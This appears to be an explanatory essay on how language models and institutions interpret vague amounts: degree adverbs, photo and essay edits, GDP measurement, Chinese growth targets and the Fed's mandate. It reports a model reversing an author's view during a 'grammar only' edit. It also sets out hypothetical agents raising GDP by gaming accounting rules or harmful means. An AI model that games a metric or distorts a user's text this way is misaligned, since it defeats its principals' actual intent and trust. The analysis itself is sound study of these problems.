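In the simulation, a fixed calculation turned each division of time into a financial result. The median change in that result ranged from about −$424,000 for "moderately" to about −$675,000 for the two strongest words. The dollar amounts are invented, but the difference of about $250,000 came entirely from the choice of adverb.

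Tabach made 6,620 runs in total, half with the model's randomness setting at zero and half at 0.7. This is less evidence than it sounds, because apart from a few controls the runs repeat 110 different requests, and at zero most repeats of a request gave the same answer. The answers varied more at 0.7, but this did not restore the missing distinctions, as there were six different medians instead of five.

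### Reading the room to move

Most of the runs used a second version of the request, which told the model the current share, one of ten values between 0 and 89 per cent. Tabach then measured how well the starting share and the adverb each accounted for the share the model chose. The starting share scored 0.782 and the adverb 0.079, on a scale where 1 means that a factor accounts for all the variation in rank.

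Part of that contrast arises because the figures measure the final share, which depends on the starting share. An agent that always added 2 points for "slightly" and 10 for "drastically" would use the words with perfect consistency. The starting share would still account for most of the variation in its final shares, because starting shares range from 0 to 89 and so differ by far more than 10 points.

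The changes shrank as the starting share rose, which is better evidence that the model took that share into account. At starting shares of 0 and 5 per cent, the stronger words led to shares about 40 points higher than the weaker words did. At 50 per cent the gap was 5 points. At 75 per cent there was no gap, because all ten words, including those asking for slight and drastic increases, gave a median of 80 per cent, a rise of 5 points.

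It makes sense to move less when there is less room. A listener who relies on what is normal in a setting would also move less, because large increases from a high share are rare. Treating "slightly" and "drastically" alike is harder to defend, though people might do something similar. Tabach had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, but plans to collect some.

At a starting share of 89 per cent, the model sometimes did nothing. With the randomness at zero, it made no change in 121 of 300 runs and replied in words instead, typically pointing out that the shares must add up to 100. Whether it acted depended heavily on the adverb:

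| Word | Runs with no change, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Each of the five weakest words | 0 |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 30 each |
| Dramatically | 29 |
| Drastically | 2 |

The weak words led to small increases. The refusal of "considerably" can be defended, because no considerable increase is possible with 11 points left, and the reply at least told the user so. "Drastically" usually raised the share to about 91 per cent, close to the most the simulation allowed. According to Tabach, the model took this word to mean "as much as possible", which an agent can always obey, however little room is left. If so, the model took "considerably" to mean a normal improvement and "drastically" to mean a maximal one, though most people would use the two words interchangeably.

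In both experiments, the models put degree words in a rough order but did not give them amounts that a user could depend on. Qwen3-14B left far too wide a gap between "somewhat" and "much", while Claude Haiku 4.5 treated four weaker words the same. Both models handled exact numbers almost perfectly. Loyola and colleagues could tell when a step was too large because each of their colours had a target. Tabach's request had no correct answer, so that study shows inconsistency but not overshoot. Tabach also tested only increases, and "slightly reduce" may work differently.

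### Photographs and essays

Both experiments used small models and artificial tasks. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) has since tested two larger and far more capable models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on something closer to ordinary work. The models received photographs with the request "Retouch this image as best as possible" and responded by setting 13 sliders in a photo editor. They were given each slider's range, but no examples and no hint of which settings were usual.

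Claude Opus 5 made small changes. The exposure slider, which controls brightness, ran from −5 to +12, and each unit doubles the light. The median setting was +0.25, or about 19 per cent more light, and four fifths of the settings lay between −0.15 and +0.65. On contrast and saturation sliders that went up to 100, the medians were 14 and 10. The model seems to have learned which settings photographers normally use, and it wasn't moving each slider by a fixed fraction of its range.

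"As best as possible" means maximizing quality, and a photograph's quality peaks at a moderate brightness. An agent that maximizes quality therefore has good reason to move the slider only a little, so the small settings don't show that the model would hold back from pushing an open-ended quantity.

Whether the changes were the right size is less clear. Goyal and colleagues compared each edit with an expert's version of the same photograph, using a standard measure of colour difference. A lower figure means a closer match:

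| Version | General photographs | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.72 | 7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.40 | 10.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.92 | 11.09 |

Both models' edits were slightly closer to the expert's version than the unedited picture was on the general photographs, but further from it on the portraits. As with the colours, a larger distance doesn't show whether a model went too far or in the wrong direction. The portrait retoucher had also worked on particular parts of the picture, which sliders for the whole image can't reproduce. An expert's version isn't the only good one, and both models' edits scored better than the originals on most of the automatic quality measures that Goyal and colleagues used. The 157 people in the study never compared an edit with the unedited photograph, so their votes don't show whether they would have preferred the edits to the originals.

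Even a capable agent needs to know a quantity's current level to choose a sensible change to it. A preparatory trial with five photographs showed this, in agreement with what Tabach found about starting levels. The prompt didn't give the current colour temperature, and both models assumed that neutral was lower than it was and turned the pictures blue. This stopped being a problem once the prompt included the current value.

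Developers of image editors have begun to treat direction and amount separately. The scoring guide in *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026), a collection of training examples for image editing, gives a middle mark to an edit that goes in the right direction but is "too mild, too strong" or mixed with other changes. *IEA* (2026), which presents a photo-editing assistant for amateurs, starts with slider settings that people have used and has a model write the request an amateur might have made, with adverbs of degree and no numbers. The assistant can then learn which amounts go with which words.

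Other systems give the user a separate control for strength. General image editors need one because, according to *NumeriKontrol* (2025), they can make simple adjustments but don't follow the number in the instruction. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) adds a strength setting that runs up to 1, the full edit. If a user sets it above 1, the system usually produces the same full edit or a weaker one.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' revisions of text with people's. In 2021, students wrote 86 essays about self-driving cars, then revised them after an expert had commented on them. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three of the smaller commercial models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. They measured how far each revision changed the mix of words, with a score that is zero when two texts use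 the same words equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When asked for a general revision, claude-haiku averaged 0.476, and gpt-5-mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns than the drafts had. The students rarely changed the frequency of any kind of word by more than 5 per cent. In one case, claude-haiku was asked to correct the grammar of a passage whose author thought that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks. It wrote instead that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the advantages.

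The students' revisions show what people do, which may not be what a reader or teacher would have wanted. Writers are often reluctant to cut their own sentences, and some of the models' larger changes may have been improvements. But that doesn't justify large changes when the instruction was "minimal", because the word clearly means a small amount.

Language models also do not always overdo changes to a text. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports a test in which prompts specified the strength of a stylistic quality, such as formality at 2 out of 7. These numbers had only about half as much effect on the text as steering the model's output directly.

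### Taking the amount from context, or asking

Models do much better when the context contains the missing amount. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro built structures out of coloured blocks, following instructions that sometimes left out a number or a colour. After "stack three green blocks", for example, the next instruction might be to build a yellow stack beside the green one, with no height given, and the sensible guess is three. When the speaker left out only what the context supplied, GPT-5.1 filled the gap as expected 98 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89 per cent.

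This is easier than deciding how much darker "darker" is, because the model can copy the number. Still, it suggests that models can use context to supply an amount, and that they had trouble with colours and working time partly because they lacked context.

Bila and colleagues also let the models ask questions before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Asking once and then building correctly therefore scores 5 points, and guessing scores more on average only if it is right more than three-quarters of the time. One speaker's omissions always had the obvious solution, so the best policy was never to ask. The other speaker's omissions had the obvious solution in only 4 of 12 cases, so guessing it would score −3.3 points on average and the best policy was to ask every time.

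No model learned to treat the two speakers differently. For each speaker, a model received 20 instructions, 12 of them with something missing:

| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 guessed almost every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked almost every time, whether the speaker was reliable or unreliable. But when the researchers had them rate their confidence instead, both models gave noticeably lower ratings with the unreliable speaker. In an earlier version of the game, half of the human players asked at least one question, even though they never got an answer. Those players asked on 37 per cent of trials with the unreliable speaker and 28 per cent with the reliable one.

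Some designers specify in the instructions when the system should ask. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that touches people and adjusts its movements when they speak. If someone says only "This doesn't feel good", which names neither a quantity nor an amount, the robot is instructed to change nothing and ask a short, open question that doesn't suggest speed or force as the cause. If the person has already asked for one change and now says "a little more", the robot adjusts the same quantity again.

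## Raising GDP: what a small rise and a very large rise consist of

Someone who says "raise GDP" nearly always means real GDP, which leaves out changes in prices. If every price in a country doubled, the money value of its output would double too, but people would have no more to eat or wear. The method statisticians use to remove the effect of prices determines which changes in an economy count as a rise.

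### How statisticians build real GDP

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) says in *Estimating Methods* (2023) that it usually adjusts spending on a single kind of good for price changes by dividing it by a price index. If people spend $14 on a good whose price has risen 12 per cent since the reference year, they have bought $12.50 worth at the reference year's prices.

Combining different goods is harder, because a tonne of coal plus a tonne of sugar isn't two tonnes of anything useful. Statisticians add up values instead, so they have to decide which year's prices to use. The BEA illustrates the problem with fruit:

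| | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Quantity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | $0.20 | 10 | $0.25 | 20 |
| Oranges | $0.10 | 30 | $0.20 | 20 |

Total spending rises from $5 to $9, or 80 per cent. At the first year's prices, output rises from $5 to $6, or 20 per cent. At the second year's prices, it rises from $8.50 to $9, or about 5.9 per cent. Neither year's prices are a better basis than the other's, so the BEA multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root. This gives √(1.2 × 1.059), or about 1.127, a rise of 12.7 per cent.

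In general, with prices p and quantities q in two neighbouring years, 0 and 1, the growth factor is

√[(Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀)],

where Σ means adding up over all goods. Economists call this a Fisher index. To compare years further apart, the BEA multiplies the yearly factors together, which is known as chaining. Growth of 2 per cent and then 3 per cent gives 1.02 × 1.03, or 5.06 per cent over two years.

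Until 1996 the BEA used one year's prices for every comparison. The goods whose output grows fastest also tend to become cheaper fastest, so old prices give them too much weight in later years. Wentworth (2024), in *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, illustrates the problem with electronics. At 1984 prices, a present-day phone would be worth millions of dollars, and nearly all growth since then would have come from electronics. The internet boom hardly shows at 2024 prices, because the electronics of the 1990s are worth almost nothing at those prices. Chaining avoids both results by valuing each year's changes at the prices of the time.

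### The usual rise and what people expect from it

World output normally grows by about 3 per cent a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives 3.3 per cent for 2024 in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025*, and projects 3.0 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027 in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*. Growth rates vary widely between economies. Newsquawk, a financial news service, lists the IMF's 2026 forecasts as 0.6 per cent for Japan, 0.9 for the euro area, 2.3 for the United States, 4.6 for China and 6.4 for India.

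Quarterly figures can make the normal range look wider than it is. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. That is how much it would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so output rose by about 1.1 per cent in those three months. The annual rate was 0.1 per cent at the start of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

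These figures also include growth that would have happened anyway. If a country is already growing at 2 per cent, its GDP can rise by 2 per cent without a new minister doing anything. "Raise GDP" presumably means adding to that growth, and the normal range of what a policy can add is probably much narrower than the range of growth rates.

The speaker expects the rise to consist mostly of more and better goods, which firms produce by familiar means such as new machines, better training and improved methods. Experience supports the expectation that people will then be better off. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, is highly critical of GDP as a measure but finds that higher GDP goes with greater prosperity in three comparisons: between countries at one time, between good and bad years in one country, and between one country's distant past and its present. Someone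 about to be placed in a random country should nearly always hope for one with a higher GDP.

But even familiar changes can raise the total without making anyone richer. Goetz points out in *Increasing GDP is not growth* that Finland could raise its GDP enormously by absorbing China, though its GDP per person would fall. A principal who wants people to be better off probably means GDP per person, but the instruction doesn't include the words "per person" either.

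### When the ordinary means run out

Suppose a government tells an agent to raise GDP within a year. The agent has three means, with invented limits and effects:

- Ordinary improvements, such as better machines, can supply up to 3 percentage points of growth. Each point adds 1 unit to people's welfare.
- Longer working hours can supply up to 5 more points. Each takes away 0.5 units, because the lost rest and family time outweigh the extra goods.
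- Rearranged accounts can supply any number of points. Each takes away 1 unit, because people go to trouble and expense without producing more.

People can raise GDP by rearranging accounts because it leaves out much of the work they do for themselves. One reader of Wentworth's essay suggests that two parents who look after their own children should each take a job minding the other's. If each earns $20,000, GDP rises by $40,000, and the children get no more care than before. The cooking that friends do for each other adds nothing to GDP, but it would if they opened restaurants and charged. Statisticians have closed some of these gaps. In Britain they count homeowners as paying rent to themselves, so owners who swapped houses and paid each other rent would add little or nothing to GDP.

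An agent who uses the best means first gets these results:

| Rise in GDP | Points from ordinary improvements | Points from longer hours | Points from rearranged accounts | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 3% | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 5% | 3 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 8% | 3 | 5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1.5 |

Welfare peaks when GDP rises by 3 per cent and is back to its starting level at 8.5 per cent. A government that had only seen rises of up to 3 per cent would have found that each percentage point added exactly 1 unit of welfare, so it might reasonably expect a 10 per cent rise to add 10 units. An agent that pushes GDP past the peak is over-optimizing, and AI researchers have proved theorems about when this happens.

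The agent has done nothing wrong in the last row. The −1.5 is the best available result for a rise of 10 per cent in one year, since ordinary improvements can supply no more than 3 of the 10 points. For a rise of 30 per cent, they could supply at most a tenth. The government can't fix this by telling the agent to use only ordinary improvements, because rises this large would then be impossible.

A small rise is safe only if the agent uses the means in the right order, and an agent that cares only about GDP has no reason to do so. It might well start with whatever is easiest. If that is rearranging accounts, a 2 per cent rise changes welfare by −2 instead of +2, which makes "raise GDP by 2 per cent" an ambiguous manipulation. The agent departs from the presupposed realization at the first percentage point of growth if it starts with longer hours, but only after the third if it starts with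 ordinary improvements.

The limit in the example is for a single year. If ordinary improvements can supply another 3 per cent every year, they will raise GDP by 12.6 per cent in four years without the other two means. A principal who wants a 10 per cent rise may therefore get a good or a bad one depending on the deadline. The limit also differs between countries. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year for long periods through ordinary means, largely by building up machinery and copying methods that richer countries already used.

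### Growth targets in China

An agent given a specific amount to reach may still use unexpected means to reach it. China's local officials have worked under explicit growth targets for decades, and many have had reason to think their careers depended on meeting them. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, found that between 1979 and 1995 provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no such advantage for members of the party's Central Committee, for whom connections mattered more. Growth may have helped officials' careers less than they believed, but the belief was enough to influence their behavior.

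Provinces also typically set higher targets than the national government, and cities set higher targets than their provinces (Li, Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2019, *Target Setting in Tournaments*). The paper attributes this to competition for promotion at each level. If the national target were 8 per cent and each of three lower levels added one percentage point, a county official would have to deliver 11 per cent. Nobody in the capital would have asked for 11 per cent, or checked whether the county had enough ordinary improvements to reach it.

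Some officials reported false figures to cover the shortfall. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a province in the north-east, said officials there had faked fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. A year later Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40 per cent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. At about the same time, the Binhai district of Tianjin cut its reported GDP for 2016 from about 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion.

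National statisticians knew that local figures were too high and adjusted them downwards. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, used tax records, which are harder to inflate, to test whether the adjustments were large enough. They concluded that the adjustments were too small after 2008, and that official national growth was nearly two percentage points a year too high up to 2016. Other economists have considered the national figures more reliable.

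Growth in China was also real and lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, so the false figures don't show that the targets did more harm than good. They do show that an exact target doesn't specify how to reach it, and that raising the target makes unwanted means more attractive. Unlike the three means in the invented example, which include longer hours and paid babysitting, a false figure raises the GDP reported to the principal without raising GDP itself.

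### Going round in a circle

Faking figures breaks the rules of national accounting. Wentworth describes a way to raise real GDP that follows the BEA's rules exactly and still leaves people with nothing extra. An economy has two goods, A and B:

| Year | Amount and price of A | Amount and price of B | Growth factor since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 units at $1 | 1 unit at $10 | |
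| 2 | 1 unit at $1 | 10 units at $10 | 5.05 |
| 3 | 1 unit at $10 | 10 units at $1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 units at $10 | 1 unit at $1 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 10 units at $1 | 1 unit at $10 | 1 |

Prices don't change between years 1 and 2, so the two halves of the Fisher formula are equal. Output is worth 10 × $1 + 1 × $10 = $20 in year 1 and 1 × $1 + 10 × $10 = $101 in year 2. The growth factor is √(101/20 × 101/20), or 5.05. In year 3 the prices swap but the amounts stay the same, so there is no real growth. In year 4 people switch back to A, which now costs $10, and output again rises from $20 to $101. Then the prices swap back.

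The chained index has risen by a factor of about 25.5 (5.05 × 1 × 5.05 × 1) in four years, but the amounts and prices in year 5 are the same as in year 1. A direct comparison of the two years would show no growth, and the economy could then repeat the cycle.

Wentworth offers tongue-in-cheek advice on how a government could do this with its own purchases. It would overpay for one good, buy a lot of it, negotiate the price down, and then cut the amount back to normal, while doing the opposite with another good. Wentworth estimates that spending $100 billion in peak years would add about 0.15 per cent a year to American growth, and that spending $1 trillion and rotating among more goods would add about 3 per cent a year.

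A reader objected that traders would spoil the scheme. Anyone who saw the pattern could buy A for $1 in year 2 and sell it for $10 in year 3, then do the same with B two years later. Their buying would raise the low prices and their selling would lower the high ones until the cycle disappeared. The objection is sound for goods that can be stored for a year, but it doesn't apply to haircuts or fresh food.

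Storage can also produce a smaller version of the same error. Statisticians call the error chain drift, and in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, Diewert (2021) traces a test for it to 1901. The test adds an artificial last period identical to the first, and a sound chained price index should then end where it began. In one of Diewert's examples, a shop halves the price of a product and sales jump from 10 units to 5,000 as shoppers stock up. When the price returns to normal, sales fall to 1 unit and later recover to 10. A chained Fisher price index ends about 2 per cent too low. Spending is back where it started, so the matching index of real output must end about 2 per cent too high.

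The direction of the error depends on timing. Von Auer (2024), in *Inflation Measurement in the Presence of Stockpiling and Smoothing of Consumption*, shows that chain drift of this kind arises when amounts and prices change at different times. Shoppers who stock up push a chained price index down, while those who react late, for example because they need time to find an alternative, push it up. Wentworth's consumers react a year early, buying ten units of B at $10 just before it drops to $1. Von Auer considers early reactions unlikely unless people are managing a stock.

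Late reactions are much more natural, and they would reverse the cycle in Wentworth's economy. People would keep buying A for a year after it became expensive and only then switch to B. Each step that had multiplied measured real GDP by 5.05 would instead divide it by 5.05, so after four years it would be down by 96 per cent, again with no change in what anyone had. An economy is therefore unlikely to gain much measured growth this way without intervention. A government would have to force the early reaction with subsidies, mandates or its own purchases.

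In ordinary conditions the drift is small. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, which uses American price data from December 1999 to December 2017, estimates that it adds 0.11 per cent to measured price change. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, warns that chaining gives worse results when prices and quantities change and then change back. It still recommends yearly chaining, because long-term forces such as technological progress "do not often go into reverse".

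That is a sensible choice for measuring an economy that nobody is deliberately moving through cycles. It is less safe once a powerful agent is told to raise the index, since the agent may cause the reversals that are otherwise rare. Going back to fixed prices would stop the cycle from raising the index, but would also bring back the problem with electronics.

### Better technology without faster growth

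Measured growth can also stay modest while technology improves enormously. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, starts from the fact that real growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by their shares of spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ.

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is the share of all spending that goes on it. If a good takes 20 per cent of spending, 1 per cent more of it adds 0.2 per cent to real consumption. (Trammell leaves investment, government and trade aside at this stage.)

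Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. People already have plenty of food, so they spend more and more on music. When music takes 60 per cent of spending, GDP growth is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 per cent, and as that share keeps rising, growth falls almost to 1 per cent. Everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, but GDP grows more slowly.

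If the quartets later disappear, real GDP can only fall further. The economy then has the same food as one that never had quartets, but a lower real GDP. As in Wentworth's cycle, the index depends on the economy's path as well as its final state.

This problem would not arise if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions however rich they became. Trammell shows that under those conditions, more real consumption always means more welfare and the order of events doesn't matter. But people who are short of food spend a larger share of their money on it than billionaires do, so the conditions don't hold.

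The shift in spending can hide almost any acceleration. A good whose output grows by 100 per cent a year and takes 1 per cent of spending adds one point to growth. If its output then grows ten times as fast while its share of spending falls to 0.1 per cent, it still adds one point. In one of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so measured growth never changes. Something like this has already happened with books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and people spend their money on new books instead. Anson Ho, who recommended the essay, summarized it as arguing that technological development could accelerate by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth.

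An agent told to raise GDP could do so by keeping slow-growing new goods off the market. Trammell notes that banning string quartets would make real GDP grow faster but leave people worse off. The agent would be producing more of the usual goods by the usual means, so a principal who looked only at its output might see nothing unusual.

If machines come to do all work, including building more machines, Trammell's central case is that growth will be a million or more times faster than today's. But he is very uncertain, and gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, will keep growth from rising tenfold. Overall, he gives about a one in two chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times its current rate.

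Economists who study such scenarios often use a threshold for "explosive" growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it as a year in which world output is more than 30 per cent above its highest previous level. They compare with the previous peak so that a recovery from a slump doesn't count. If output fell from 100 to 70 and then rose to 95 in a year, it would have grown by 36 per cent, but the world would still be poorer than before the fall.

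At 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30 per cent it doubles in less than three, and after 25 years it is about 700 times as large. In Erdil and Besiroglu's account, growth that fast would come from AI systems that can replace human workers, because an economy can then use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. No country could grow that fast with only a little more training and slightly better machines. In one of their models, growth passes 30 per cent if a digital worker costs about $15,000 to build and the economy invests at least a fifth of its income. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and named regulation and shortages of land and energy among the things that could prevent it.

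Growth of that kind might be very good for people, even though every new means in the invented example did harm. But the evidence a principal has linking GDP to prosperity comes from growth of a few per cent a year, by means that would supply only a small part of a 30 per cent rise. Because of the shift in spending that Trammell describes, GDP could also cross the threshold without making people much better off, or stay below it despite considerable change.

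### Enough, or as much as possible

Supporters of post-growth economics argue that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give three reasons: economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

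O'Neill and colleagues propose satisficing instead. In their version, a society sets several thresholds and tries to meet them all, without pushing any one quantity to an extreme. Exceeding one threshold doesn't make up for missing another. They take the thresholds from the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least that people need of things such as health, education and energy, and its outer ring marks limits on environmental pressures such as climate change and water use. They think a society should stay between the two, and suggest measures such as legal caps on resource use, because people often consume more when production becomes more efficient.

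O'Neill and colleagues apply the same idea to instructions for AI. If people told a powerful AI system to maximize GDP, it might treat human beings as resources for further growth. They find it harder to imagine this outcome if the instruction were to get humanity "into the Doughnut".

The proposal has an advantage over "raise GDP" because it specifies what the principal wants and how much of it is enough. An agent who arranged for parents to mind each other's children would raise GDP but bring nobody closer to the inner ring. But satisficing can still require large changes. By O'Neill and colleagues' own account, humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. An agent would have to transform the world economy to get everyone inside the rings, and the thresholds don't specify how. A disaster is harder to imagine under this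 proposal, but that is weak evidence that it won't happen.

People who favour faster growth deny that there is such a thing as enough. Among them are the "effective accelerationists", a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. O'Neill and colleagues, who oppose the movement, summarize its view as being that everything good comes from growth and that human needs and wants are infinite. If wants have no limit, any threshold will leave some of them unmet.

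Readers who replied to Goetz's essay defended growth more moderately, from experience. They noted that recessions do obvious harm, that growth in China rescued vast numbers of people from poverty, and that a larger economy yields more tax revenue for things like science. The Chinese example doesn't count against O'Neill and colleagues, who object to growth as a goal in wealthy nations. Recessions are a harder case for them, because firms and governments in rich countries have made plans that depend on growth, and people lose their jobs when it stops. O'Neill and colleagues would reply that this is a reason to reorganize the economy, for example by guaranteeing everyone a job.

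Both sides could accept 2 per cent growth from better medicines and cleaner power stations. They disagree about whether a rich country that already has this should want more. The experience that growth's defenders cite strongly supports ordinary growth by ordinary means, and catching up in poor countries. It gives much weaker support to growing "as much as possible", because no country has ever tried to find out what the last few percentage points of growth would consist of.

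## Maximum employment: how the Federal Reserve estimates an unstated level

Unlike China's planners, who gave local officials a growth rate to reach, the United States Congress gave no figures when it set the goals of its central bank, the Federal Reserve or "Fed", in 1977. The law, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*, lists the goals as "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Most people call the first two the dual mandate.

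The Fed pursues both goals mainly by moving one interest rate, the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. When the rate falls, households and firms borrow and spend more, and firms hire more people. The Fed therefore has to decide how much employment is enough.

### A maximum with conditions

"Maximum employment" sounds like an instruction to raise employment as far as possible. In 1944, with millions of Americans in the armed forces and arms factories, unemployment averaged 1.2 per cent. A peacetime government could also raise employment by abolishing pensions and closing universities.

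The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) defines maximum employment as the highest level the economy can achieve "on a sustained basis" while prices remain stable. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026), the economist Fernando Martin adds that the jobs should go to people who want them, so policy hasn't failed when someone chooses to retire, study or run a household.

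Even then some unemployment remains, because finding a job takes time. Suppose that each month 1.5 per cent of people with jobs leave or lose them, and 35 per cent of unemployed people find one. Unemployment, u, settles at the percentage where the two flows are equal:

0.015 × (100 − u) = 0.35 × u,

which gives u = 4.1. If workers became more settled and only 1.2 per cent left their jobs each month, unemployment would settle at 3.3 per cent. The Fed can't do much about how often people change jobs, so part of what determines the maximum is outside its control.

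### The 4 per cent goal of 1978

Senator Hubert Humphrey complained in 1976 that governments had "conveniently ignored" a 1946 law that also promised maximum employment, Steelman recounts in *Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 (Humphrey-Hawkins)*. He proposed explicit numerical goals, and government jobs for the unemployed if the country missed them.

Congress rejected the guaranteed jobs but passed a law with numerical goals in October 1978, nine months after Humphrey's death. The U.S. Code's *Medium-term economic goals and policies respecting full employment and balanced growth* calls for unemployment of at most 3 per cent among people aged 20 and over, and at most 4 per cent among those aged 16 and over, within about five years. Inflation was also supposed to fall to 3 per cent and later to zero, but only if this didn't interfere with the employment goal.

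These were goals for the president's economic reports, and the law allowed the president to change the timetable, which Jimmy Carter soon did. Carter (1980) reported in *Annual Message to the Congress* that consumer prices had risen by over 13 per cent in 1979. The Fed under Paul Volcker then raised interest rates sharply. Inflation fell to roughly 3 per cent by 1983, while unemployment rose from about 7 per cent to more than 10.

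Volcker told senators in 1981 that 4 per cent unemployment could not be reached in the short run. He also denied that a little more inflation would bring full employment, since the country had tried this and "found out that doesn't work". Annual average unemployment didn't fall to 4 per cent until 2000. The goals were still in the Code in May 2026, but the Fed doesn't use them to set policy.

### Inferring the level from inflation

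When few people are looking for work, firms have to offer higher wages to attract them, and they pass some of the cost on in prices. Economists therefore look for the unemployment rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. In a simple model,

change in inflation over a year = −a × (u − u\*),

where u is actual unemployment, u\* is the rate consistent with stable inflation, and a measures how strongly inflation responds.

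If a is 0.5 and u\* is 6 per cent, a central bank that holds unemployment at 4 per cent adds one percentage point to inflation every year. After five years inflation is five points higher, and bringing it back down takes about two and a half years of 10 per cent unemployment. This is why the Fed's definition includes the words "on a sustained basis".

Nobody can observe u\* directly, so economists infer it from past inflation. If inflation rose by 1 point in a year of 4 per cent unemployment and fell by 0.5 in a year of 7 per cent, a straight line through the two results crosses zero at 6 per cent, which is the estimate of u\*. If an oil shock had added a point to inflation in the second year, so that it rose by 0.5 instead of falling, the line would cross zero at 10 per cent. In practice, economists use decades of data and try to allow for oil prices, but they can still mistake a shock for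 a change in u\*.

The Fed can't find out what level of employment counts as the maximum by asking Congress, because Congress doesn't know either. This differs from the case of the café manager who had to guess how far to raise prices, since the manager could have phoned the owner.

Policymakers therefore check other signs, such as the growth of payrolls and the number of vacancies per unemployed person. The unemployment rate alone can mislead them because it leaves out people who want a job but have given up looking. Martin calls the final assessment "a judgment call".

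The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September show why inflation alone isn't enough to judge whether employment is too high. Inflation was about 3.8 per cent in August, which in the simple model might suggest that too many people had jobs. But hourly earnings had grown by only 3.1 per cent in a year, more slowly than the year before. If productivity rises by 1.5 per cent, wage growth of 3.1 per cent raises the labour cost of each unit of output by only about 1.6 per cent. The Fed's staff attributed most of the recent rise in inflation to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and higher prices for technology goods.

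Several times a year, each policymaker also reports the unemployment rate they expect the economy to return to if no new shocks occur and the Fed sets policy well. Good policy by definition aims at maximum employment, so these figures can serve as estimates of the normal rate. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, lists these figures from 2009 onward in the series *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate*.

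In March 2026 the median estimate was 4.2 per cent, according to FRED. The lowest was 3.8 per cent and the midpoint of the range was 4.15, so the highest must have been 4.5. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about 1.2 million people.

### An ambitious level in the 1970s

In the 1960s the White House's economic advisers treated 4 per cent unemployment as full employment, and the figure remained influential well into the 1970s. Later estimates put the rate consistent with stable inflation in the 1970s at around 6 per cent. Unemployment averaged 5.6 per cent in 1972, which looked 1.6 points too high at the time but was slightly too low by the later estimates.

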